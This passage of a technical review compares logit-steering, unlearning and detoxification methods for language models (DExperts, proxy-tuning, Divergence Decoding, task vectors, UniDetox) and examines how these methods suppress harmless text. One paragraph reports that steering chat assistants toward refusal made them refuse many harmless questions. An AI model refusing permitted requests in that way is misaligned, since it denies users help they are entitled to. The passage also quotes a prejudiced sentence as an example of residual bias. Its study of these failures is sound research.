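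The truthfulness result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of often misleading questions. At 70B, 92.3 percent of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8 percent for the directly tuned model. Evasive answers can't explain much of the difference, since 92.8 and 93.8 percent of the two models' answers were informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some knowledge that steering its output leaves intact.

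Their analysis of individual tokens fits this explanation. On TruthfulQA, proxy-tuning gave the biggest boost to words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". In mathematics, it raised the probability of tokens by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct. The small models therefore seem to contribute mainly style and reasoning steps, while the facts come from the large one.

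On TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising as the control strength increased from 0.2 to 2.0, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. This may be because stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

#### Code, fixed formats and a closed model

Proxy-tuning worked less well for programming. The expert, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model specialized in Python, had a 68.9 percent chance on its own of solving a task from the CodexEval benchmark within ten attempts. Steering the 13B model with it gave 65.7 percent, and steering the 70B model gave 70.7 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for a directly tuned 70B model. On a second benchmark, the small expert alone scored higher than both combinations. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that a larger general model adds little once the small one has specialized.

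"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" also trains a small expert on worked math solutions that mark the final answer with four hash symbols. The proxy-tuned models used this mark in more than 99.7 percent of their solutions, although only the small expert had learned it. Truncating the candidate tokens, as DExperts does, would probably have blocked the new format.

In the last experiment, Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, whose weights are private. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only five tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news and adjusted the probabilities of the four answer letters. Their expert was Llama 2 7B, trained further on articles retrieved for these questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, even though the expert alone reached only 37.2 percent. In practice, nobody would know the questions in advance, so the gain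 might be smaller.

### Divergence Decoding: acting as if data had never been seen

Merchant and Levy use the DExperts formula to remove the influence of particular training data from a model's output without retraining the model. They add the logits of a small model trained only on the data to keep and subtract those of a small model trained on the data to remove. A company might need this when a person asks it to remove private information, or when a court finds that its model reproduces copyrighted text.

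They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget fictitious facts. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the two small models had about 1 billion parameters each. Higher scores are better, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
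| Divergence Decoding, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank version | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO (changes the weights) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The DExperts formula came very close to the retrained model on every score. None of the earlier methods in the comparison scored above 0.67. The rank version suppresses the 20 tokens with the largest divergence instead of adjusting logits by degrees. It has the highest overall score but is further from the goal of matching the retrained model, because it forgets more thoroughly than a model that was never trained on the data.

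Merchant and Levy consider removing too much information acceptable when the target is toxic content but harmful in other uses. For example, an investor might want a model to assess the economy using only what was known before the 2008 financial crisis. If too much information has been removed, the model would rate a crisis as less likely than well-informed people did at the time.

The method did less well on MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles. It was only slightly better than the best alternatives on questions about the articles and less effective at preventing word-for-word repetition, which simple filters do well.

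Merchant and Levy also tried small models from other families, matching tokens with the same spelling or a common beginning because the vocabularies differ from Llama's. They describe the results as close to those of models from the same family, but the overall scores on TOFU were between 0.44 and 0.59, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for same-family models. The cross-family scores were also below those of the best methods that change the weights.

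#### Removing the two small models afterwards

Two models of 1 billion parameters each add about 25 percent to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model, but almost no delay if they run on separate processors. To avoid the extra computation, Merchant and Levy trained the large model to reproduce the combined predictions on the data to be forgotten, a process called distillation. The resulting single model scored 0.73 on TOFU.

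They calculate when this pays off. If the large model has $N$ parameters, each small one has $n$, and training goes through $d$ tokens $e$ times, distillation saves computation once the model has processed more than

$$\frac{3N}{2n}\,e\,d+e\,d$$

tokens. With 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and 10 passes, that is 130 times the size of the data to forget. A company with many users would soon reach this number, while someone running a single experiment might not.

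Merchant and Levy suggest also using their method against toxicity but did not test this use. They would subtract a small model trained on toxic content and add one trained on the same kind of data as the large model. Unlike the two sets of comments in DExperts, the small models' training texts would come from different sources, so the subtraction could also penalize harmless features of style.

### Subtracting weights instead of logits

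Distillation still requires the small models during training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, instead apply the subtraction once, to the weights themselves. They tune a copy of the model on toxic text and compute the difference between its weights $\theta^-$ and the original weights $\theta$. They call this difference a task vector. Then they move the original model in the opposite direction:

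$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\lambda(\theta^--\theta)=(1+\lambda)\theta-\lambda\theta^-.$$

This looks like the anti-expert-only form of DExperts, with weights in place of logits. The two would give the same result if a model's logits changed linearly with its weights. Tuning on toxic text would then change the logits by $z^--z$, and moving the weights in the opposite direction, scaled by $\lambda$, would change them by $-\lambda(z^--z)$, giving final logits of $(1+\lambda)z-\lambda z^-$. Real networks behave this way only approximately and for small weight changes, so the equivalence explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

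Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then generated 1,000 texts with each version of the model and scored their toxicity with the classifier Detoxify. They also measured the changed model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which shows how well it predicts that text.

| | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
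| Tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Tuned on nontoxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | more than $10^{10}$ |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Subtracting the task vector cut the number of toxic texts by five sixths with little loss of fluency. It also worked better than tuning on nontoxic comments, which agrees with the finding in DExperts that contrasting good and bad examples works better than using good examples alone. Training the model directly to make toxic comments less likely left the model unusable. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

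The edited model runs as fast as the original and needs no additional memory, but the method is less flexible than DExperts. The toxic copy must have the same architecture as the model being edited, so a small anti-expert can't steer a large model. The method also needs access to the weights, and using a different strength for each request requires changing them each time.

The result may not carry over to larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama 2 7B without harming its general abilities. According to the paper, the toxic vector shares components with the vectors for other tasks, so subtracting it also removes useful skills. Its method compares the toxic vector with those of seven models tuned on unrelated material, such as physics books and instructions, and subtracts only what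 is unique to the toxic one. The nontoxic expert has a similar function in DExperts.

### Putting the contrast into training data

*UniDetox* (2025) uses the contrast between an ordinary model and one tuned on toxic text to generate detoxifying text, then fine-tunes other models on it. This works even when the models have different vocabularies, which prevent transferring logits, or different architectures, which prevent transferring weights. The settings chosen for one model also work for others, whereas DExperts needs a suitable control strength for each.

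*Detoxification for LLM* starts from existing toxic texts and rewrites them, so that a company could clean its training data before using it. The process has four steps:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5 3B, receives a toxic text and an instruction to rewrite it in an acceptable form.
2. While it writes, the program lowers the logits of tokens that a small model tuned on hate speech prefers.
3. The program generates several versions at different temperatures and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.
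4. Another model is fine-tuned on a sample of 640 rewritten texts.

Unlike DExperts, the second step subtracts a multiple of the absolute value of the toxic model's logits. This is questionable because adding an arbitrary constant to all of those logits would change the penalty without changing the toxic model's probabilities.

#### Comparison with DExperts on larger models

*Detoxification for LLM* compares the rewritten data with UniDetox and DExperts on four base models. The prompts were hateful statements from ToxiGen about categories of people that the training data covered. Each cell gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations, scored by Detoxify, and then the perplexity.

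| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | OPT 6.7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.54 / 17.5 | 0.59 / 7.5 | 0.79 / 16.7 | 0.59 / 10.7 |
| DExperts | 0.48 / 18.1 | 0.45 / 10.6 | 0.60 / 26.7 | 0.29 / 28.2 |
| UniDetox | 0.42 / 11.3 | 0.28 / 7.0 | 0.26 / 10.9 | 0.31 / 10.7 |
| Rewritten data | 0.18 / 21.5 | 0.16 / 18.4 | 0.16 / 22.9 | 0.13 / 25.0 |

DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by 11 to 51 percent, compared with 75 percent in its original experiment. The prompts probably account for much of the difference, because the original ones were nontoxic. UniDetox did better than DExperts on three of the four models and had much lower perplexity on all of them. Training on the rewritten data removed the most toxicity, between 67 and 80 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a fall from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT-2 XL, but 0.42 is UniDetox's score, and the untreated model's is 0.54.)

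However, the two training methods made the text less varied. Dist-3 was 0.44–0.46 for the untreated models and 0.40–0.46 with DExperts, but fell to 0.26–0.37 with UniDetox and 0.21–0.26 with the rewritten data. UniDetox's low perplexity may therefore partly reflect repetition. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed less. For Llama 2, it fell from 40.9 percent to 37.8 percent with DExperts and to about 38.6 percent with either training method.

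The rewriting method also had an advantage in the evaluation, since Detoxify both helped select the rewritten texts and scored the results.

It is unclear how much the subtraction contributes. For GPT-2 XL, training on texts rewritten with the instruction alone left the toxicity probability at 0.48, and adding the toxic model lowered it to 0.26. For the other three models, the instruction alone lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.25, and adding the toxic model lowered it only slightly further. On Llama 2, ordinary contrastive decoding scored 0.15, slightly better than the new version's 0.16. With a larger rewriting model, Qwen2.5 7B, the subtraction had almost no effect. A capable model may therefore be able to clean text by following an instruction, without an anti-expert.

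Some of the rewritten texts also remain prejudiced. One original text uses a slur to claim that Jews are in charge, and its rewrite drops the slur but still says that "the Jews have taken control". A model trained on such text would learn to express the same hostility in more polite words, which a toxicity classifier is less likely to detect.

In a supplementary test on Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction tuning, the rewritten data lowered the toxicity probability from 0.55 to 0.20, and UniDetox lowered it to 0.35. MMLU accuracy fell from 47.2 percent to 44.2 percent with the rewritten data and to 38.5 percent with UniDetox. The test did not include DExperts.

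## When the anti-expert suppresses harmless text

An anti-expert learns whatever is common in its training text. In toxic comments, that includes abuse, but also ordinary grammar, informal spelling, recurring topics and the names of targeted groups. The anti-expert gives all of these a higher probability, so subtracting its logits penalizes all of them unless the expert cancels the penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next word could be the name of a group, such as "Muslim". The base model gives it a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.10, because toxic comments mention the group so often. What happens at $\alpha=2$ depends on the expert:

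- If the expert also gives the word 0.02, the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is 0.2, and the formula divides the word's weight by 25. The anti-expert-only form does the same, because there the base model takes the expert's place.
- An expert tuned on harmless comments from the same site might give the word 0.06, since people there also discuss the group without abusing it. The ratio is then 0.6, and the formula divides the weight by only 2.8.

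The base model would generate the word one time in 50. If the other words keep their weights, the first steered model would generate it about one time in 1,200 and the second about one time in 140. The penalty reflects how often commenters on that site attack the group, even though the word isn't abusive in any of these cases.

The penalty on a group's name applies where the text could first mention the group. Once the name appears, all three models condition on it, and the anti-expert gives a high probability to an insult as the next word. Subtracting that prediction makes the insult less likely. The same anti-expert can therefore reduce both abuse of a group and harmless mentions of it.

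### Fluency and variety

The most direct evidence that the anti-expert suppresses harmless text comes from the anti-expert-only form of DExperts, which has no tuned expert to offset that suppression. In Liu and colleagues' detoxification experiment, this form lowered GPT-2's maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.352 but doubled perplexity and cut Dist-3 from 0.85 to 0.73.

The subtraction must cause the doubling of perplexity, because this form also amplifies the base model's own preferences, which by itself would lower perplexity. The increase doesn't show which words lost probability.

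The fall in Dist-3 is harder to interpret. Dist-1 stayed at 0.58, so the continuations used as many different words for their length as before. Three-word phrases may have recurred more often, or the continuations may have been shorter. A ten-word text contains only eight three-word phrases, so its Dist-3 can't exceed 0.8.

Schick and colleagues call self-debiasing "often overly aggressive in filtering out harmless words". They cite the perplexity of self-debiased models on Wikipedia articles, which contain little that needs suppressing. For GPT-2 XL, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 18 percent at the strongest setting. RoBERTa's perplexity rose from 8.6 to 9.7 at $\lambda=50$ but only to 8.8 at $\lambda=10$.

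Human raters noticed no such loss. They found 91.0 percent of the self-debiased continuations coherent, compared with 86.3 percent of GPT-2's own, and rated them slightly more fluent. The two findings are compatible because perplexity measures how likely the model is to produce existing articles, while raters judge only the text it wrote, which can read well without the words it avoided.

The same distinction limits the DExperts results, where perplexity is measured on the steered model's own output. A model that never mentioned a certain group could still score well. Perplexity on held-out text is more informative. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), which introduced UDDIA, concludes that methods acting during generation, including UDDIA, detoxify best but predict held-out text less well than models trained further on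 clean documents.

### Easy tokens in contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small model from a large one, can suppress correct text when only the difference between the two models counts. Li and colleagues point out that the small model has learned many simple things correctly, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and that penalizing everything it predicts would penalize these too.

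One example is the word "unicorn", which the tokenizer splits into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", the large and small models both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its score, the difference between the two log probabilities, is only 0.0006, so "orn" ranks below many bad continuations. A nonsensical token with a probability of 0.002 under the large model and 0.001 under the small one would score 0.69.

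The method's cut-off corrects this error by excluding every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. When the large model assigns "orn" a probability of 0.99, all other tokens together have 0.01, so only "orn" remains.

DExperts is less prone to this error because its formula includes the base model's probability. If the expert and anti-expert assign "orn" the same probability, it keeps its weight of 0.99. At $\alpha=2$, a token with a base probability of 0.001 would need an expert-to-anti-expert probability ratio of more than 31 to overtake "orn", and candidate truncation would already have removed that token.

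### Knowledge, refusals and sensitive subjects

If subtracting the anti-expert suppresses harmless text, it might also lower scores on tests unrelated to toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* reports the accuracy of four base models on the multiple-choice test MMLU before and after adding DExperts.

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | OPT 6.7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 31.8% | 40.9% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
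| DExperts | 30.8% | 37.8% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points for three of the models. Guessing gives 25 percent on this test, so Llama 2 lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. But OPT improved by 1.5 points, and subtracting a toxic model can hardly have added to its knowledge. Changes of this size may come partly from the tuned models' small, arbitrary biases toward certain answer letters, which the control strength multiplies. The table suggests, but doesn't establish, a modest loss of knowledge.

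These base models have not learned to refuse requests, so needless refusals are mainly a problem for chat assistants. Qi and colleagues found that always steering assistants toward refusal made them refuse many more harmless questions. Their method steered using a contrast between prompts. A tuned anti-expert could behave differently because it is trained on abusive comments, which differ from ordinary questions more than a compliant answer differs from a refusal.

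Harmless text that discusses medicine or sexual health, or quotes abuse, is a harder case because it shares much of its vocabulary with text that a user might want to avoid. Schick and colleagues give the example of a prompt about building a tool that detects semen. GPT-2 XL continued it with a crude instruction involving the reader's body. With self-debiasing, the model stayed on the subject but was more clinical, describing placing a semen sample in a glass tube.

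Perspective still rated the improved version 95 percent likely to be sexually explicit and 79 percent likely to be toxic. Anyone using these scores to set the steering strength would have had a reason to increase it until the laboratory instructions disappeared too. A list of banned words can be even cruder. The list that Schick and colleagues used for comparison contains "sex", which also appears in health advice, and "tied up", which can also mean busy.

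When the anti-expert suppresses a word, the next most likely word takes its place. In an extreme case, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) fine-tuned a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters to forget the Harry Potter books. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. This did no harm, since forgetting was the aim. But in a medical answer, a fluent but false replacement could be worse than the word the anti-expert penalized.

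### Names of groups and dialects

Two groups of researchers measured how detoxification affects harmless text by or about minorities. Neither tested DExperts, but one used closely related methods and the same source of training data.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter to GPT-2 Medium. They used the same Jigsaw comments as Liu and colleagues for training and excluded disputed cases by a similar rule. They then measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets in African-American English, White-aligned English versions of those tweets, and nontoxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

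All the methods that change token probabilities made the tweets harder to predict, especially those in African-American English and those that mention minorities. With PPLM, for instance, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.

Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues strengthened GeDi's steering by increasing its exponent $\omega$, the ratio rose to about 400. This matters for DExperts because GeDi also compares predictions for toxic and nontoxic comments, and the comparison didn't prevent the gap between dialects from widening.

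Crowdworkers also saw the effect in generated text when they compared the steered models' 30-token continuations of 100 half-tweets with plain GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but every method except DAPT made the text less fluent, and quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English. The steered models tended to change the subject after these prompts, and workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often as after prompts in White-aligned English.

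Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labeled data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so the names of these groups appear more often in text labeled toxic, as in the invented example. Because four different methods showed the same bias, they attribute it to the data and expect other steering methods to have it too. Their argument applies to DExperts, but the size of the bias there is unknown, since the DExperts expert removes some of the difference between comments and other text.

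They also warn that, with such a bias, people who speak African-American English might have to switch to another dialect to get good results, and that a system that avoids a group's name can add to the stigma against that group. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, mostly studied a different method, filtering the training data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages, then trained it again on versions of the same collection without the documents that had high Perspective scores. Their strictest filter kept only 22 percent of the documents. They also tested PPLM and a filter on finished outputs.

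Strict filtering of the training data made the model worse at predicting every kind of text, especially text about women, text about ethnic minorities and tweets in African-American English. Filtering worsened predictions most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, even though the original model predicted these better than sentences about European Americans. This is weaker evidence about DExperts than the GeDi result, because filtering removes documents rather than subtracting an anti-expert.

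#### When the average hides the loss

Welbl and colleagues also prove that a small average loss doesn't rule out severe suppression. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Filtering then leaves each text with at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, can therefore rise by at most

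$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}.$$

If a filter rejected 99 of every 100 texts about women, the per-token loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046. Perplexity would rise by less than 5 percent, which looks negligible in a table.

If steering divides a harmless word's probability by 25, the loss on that word rises by 3.2, but averaged over 100 tokens this raises perplexity by only about 3 percent. Counting how often the steered model mentions each group would show the suppression more clearly.

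#### Mistakes in the toxicity scores

Toxicity scores can also wrongly flag the harmless text that remains. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most Perspective scores above 0.75. Among the outputs of their most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Further attempts to lower the score would tend to suppress that word.

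The scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. With the strictest filter, the toxicity probability was 0.22 after tweets in African-American English and 0.14 after tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters judged the average toxicity to be 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, and the margins of error were too wide to show any difference.

The rewriting experiment in *Detoxification for LLM* has a related weakness. The rewritten texts used a slightly smaller vocabulary than the originals, which the paper treats as expected because rewriting removes toxic words and "non-standard spellings". But people also use such spellings to write dialects online, so removing them can erase harmless dialect as well as abuse.

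### What each remedy fixes and leaves

To compare the remedies, suppose an insult could appear at the same position as the group's name in the first example. The insult has a probability of 0.01 under the base model, 0.10 under the anti-expert and 0.005 under an expert tuned on harmless comments from the same site. The table shows the number by which each version of the formula divides each word's weight.

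| | Name of the group | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-expert only, $\alpha=2$ | 25 | 100 |
| Anti-expert only with one-sided penalty, $\alpha=2$ | 25 | 100 |
| Same-source expert, $\alpha=2$ | 2.8 | 400 |
| Same-source expert, $\alpha=1$ | 1.7 | 20 |
| Same-source expert with balanced mentions, $\alpha=2$ | 1 | 400 |

#### Better training data

The same-source expert reduces the penalty on the group's name and increases the penalty on the insult. The name still has a penalty of 2.8 because toxic comments mention the group more often than harmless ones do.

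A developer could remove that remainder by selecting harmless comments that mention the group as often as the toxic comments do. In the example, the expert would then also give the name a probability of 0.10. But balancing removes only the differences that a developer thinks to look for, and it doesn't correct the labels. Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation, which costs more. They also suggest training methods that tolerate biased data, though they considered these far from perfect in 2021.

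Another option is an anti-expert that has learned less about harmless text. If it gave every token the same probability on such text, its logits would all be equal, and subtracting them would not change the next-token probabilities. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) applies this idea to unlearning. It subtracts the logits of a helper model trained with the usual objectives reversed, to memorize the text that should be forgotten and unlearn the text that should be kept.

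The main model in its Harry Potter experiment was Mistral 7B, tuned to follow instructions. The forget set contained 400 passages from the books, and the retain set contained 400 paragraphs of web text. Afterwards the model reproduced the books less closely than a version that had never had extra training on them, while its performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. But a book is an easier target than toxicity. Abuse occurs in discussions of almost any subject and uses mostly ordinary words, so training a helper model that captures only the abuse would be harder.

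#### Truncation and a lower control strength

Candidate truncation protects words to which the base model assigns a probability close to 1, such as, perhaps, "marriage" after "same-sex". The group's name in the example has a probability of only 0.02, so truncation doesn't protect it and may even remove it if more likely candidates already fill the nucleus.

Lowering $\alpha$ weakens every penalty. Halving it takes the square root of each number in the table, so the penalty on the name falls from 2.8 to 1.7 and the one on the insult from 400 to 20. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't make the formula better at distinguishing the two words, because that requires a change in the models' predictions.

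A setting that is mild for one model can also be severe for another. *UniDetox* reports that one setting of LM-Steer, a method that changes a model's word embeddings, raised the perplexity of OPT 6.7B to 52.35 but affected Llama 2 7B comparatively little. DExperts also did worse on OPT than on the other models, so its control strength needs checking on harmless text whenever the base model changes.

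#### One-sided penalties

A one-sided penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the anti-expert prefers and leaves all others alone. With $\ell$ for the base model's log probabilities and $\ell^-$ for the anti-expert's, the anti-expert-only form becomes

$$\tilde P=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\ell-\alpha\max(0,\ \ell^--\ell)\big).$$

The function $\max(0,x)$, called ReLU in machine learning, sets negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones. The formula must use log probabilities because adding a constant to one model's raw logits would change which differences count as positive.

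The ReLU form is algebraically the same as subtracting the union of two models. Both multiply a token's probability by $(P/P^-)^\alpha$ if the anti-expert gives the token a higher probability than the base model does, and by 1 otherwise. Dekoninck and colleagues, who introduced the union method, found that it preserves fluency better than plain subtraction, and this result therefore applies to the ReLU form too.

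A one-sided penalty avoids promoting odd words such as "quinoa", but it still suppresses the name of the group. The anti-expert gives that word the higher probability, so the formula divides the word's weight by 25, as before.

*Detoxification for LLM* narrows the penalty further, to the $k$ tokens that the toxic model favors most strongly compared with the base model. Its program calculates $k$ from the disagreement $\delta$ between the two models' predictions and the size of the vocabulary, $V$:

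$$s=\frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)},\qquad k=sV.$$

The number $s$ also sets the strength of the penalty. When the models agree, both $k$ and $s$ are small, so the program changes little. But the program can still select many tokens. With $\delta=0.1$ and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $k$ would be about 13,000, unless the developer caps it at a lower number.

The results suggest that this method did little damage to meaning. The paper uses an embedding model to compare each original text with its rewritten version. Average similarity was 0.845 when the rewriting model had only an instruction and 0.847 when the penalty was added. Yet GPT-2 XL became much less toxic after training on the texts rewritten with the penalty. This evidence concerns rewriting, where the model has an original text to guide what it keeps, unlike in open-ended generation.

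#### Steering only where there is a risk

A program could also steer only where it detects a risk and leave most tokens alone. DExperts could detect risk by measuring how much the expert and anti-expert disagree, much as MaRCo does to choose which words to mask. In the example, the two models disagree far more about the insult than about the group's name, so a threshold might leave a sentence unchanged if only the name is likely. But the threshold would turn on the subtraction for the whole position, so if the insult and the name are both possible next words, both would be penalized.

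*GAPS* (2026) tests more selective steering on newer models. It changes the models' internal activations instead of subtracting an anti-expert, so it is relevant to selective steering in general rather than to DExperts itself. Two earlier methods, CAST and DSAS, switch steering on or off for each token. *GAPS* also switches it on or off for each dimension of the activations, so it can change some of the numbers that represent a token and leave the rest.

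On Gemma 3 4B, this finer selection preserved more of the probability of correct MMLU answers at equal toxicity. CAST and DSAS lost noticeably more as the steering got stronger. On Qwen3 1.7B, the methods performed about equally over most of the range, and moderate steering of every token improved the MMLU result slightly. Finer selection helped Qwen at very high strengths, where the other methods' results dropped steeply.

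A second experiment, on removing particular concepts from the models' output, showed the opposite pattern. The finer selection made almost no difference on Gemma but clearly helped on Qwen at low and moderate strengths. Selective steering can therefore reduce the damage, but by how much depends on the model and the task.

### Judging a word before the sentence is complete

Even with these remedies, the program must choose each word before the rest of the sentence exists. Schick and colleagues point out that a word can seem undesirable after the preceding text but prove harmless once the sentence is complete. This often happens with quoted abuse and replies to hate speech. For example, a writer might begin a sentence with a quoted insult and then report that a court fined the person who shouted it.

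Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the insult is a tenth as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, while the explanation is ten times as likely. At $\alpha=2$, the insult divides the sentence's weight by 100 and the explanation multiplies it by 100, so scoring the sentence as a whole would leave its weight unchanged. Per-token decoding penalizes the insult immediately, and the explanation can't offset that penalty later because the decoder rescales the probabilities at every step.

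Text before the insult does help. If a sentence begins "The court fined him for calling her", all three models condition on those words, and an expert trained on such reports may give an insult a reasonable probability. Word order can therefore determine whether DExperts allows the insult, even when the meaning is the same.

Beam search reduces the problem somewhat, as Schick and colleagues note, because it keeps several candidate texts and can retain one with a penalized word if the following words score well enough. In self-debiasing, however, later words cannot offset a penalty, since the multipliers never exceed one. In DExperts, later ratios can exceed one, so sequential Monte Carlo could in principle recover the sentence, but only if at least one particle contained the unlikely insult and survived until the model generated the explanation.

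Tests on short continuations have the same limitation. Welbl and colleagues warn that 20 tokens can be too little context to judge toxicity, and that stopping after a fixed number of tokens can cut a harmless word short, leaving only a beginning that looks offensive. When they used longer continuations and removed incomplete sentences, Perspective's scores tended to agree better with human ratings.
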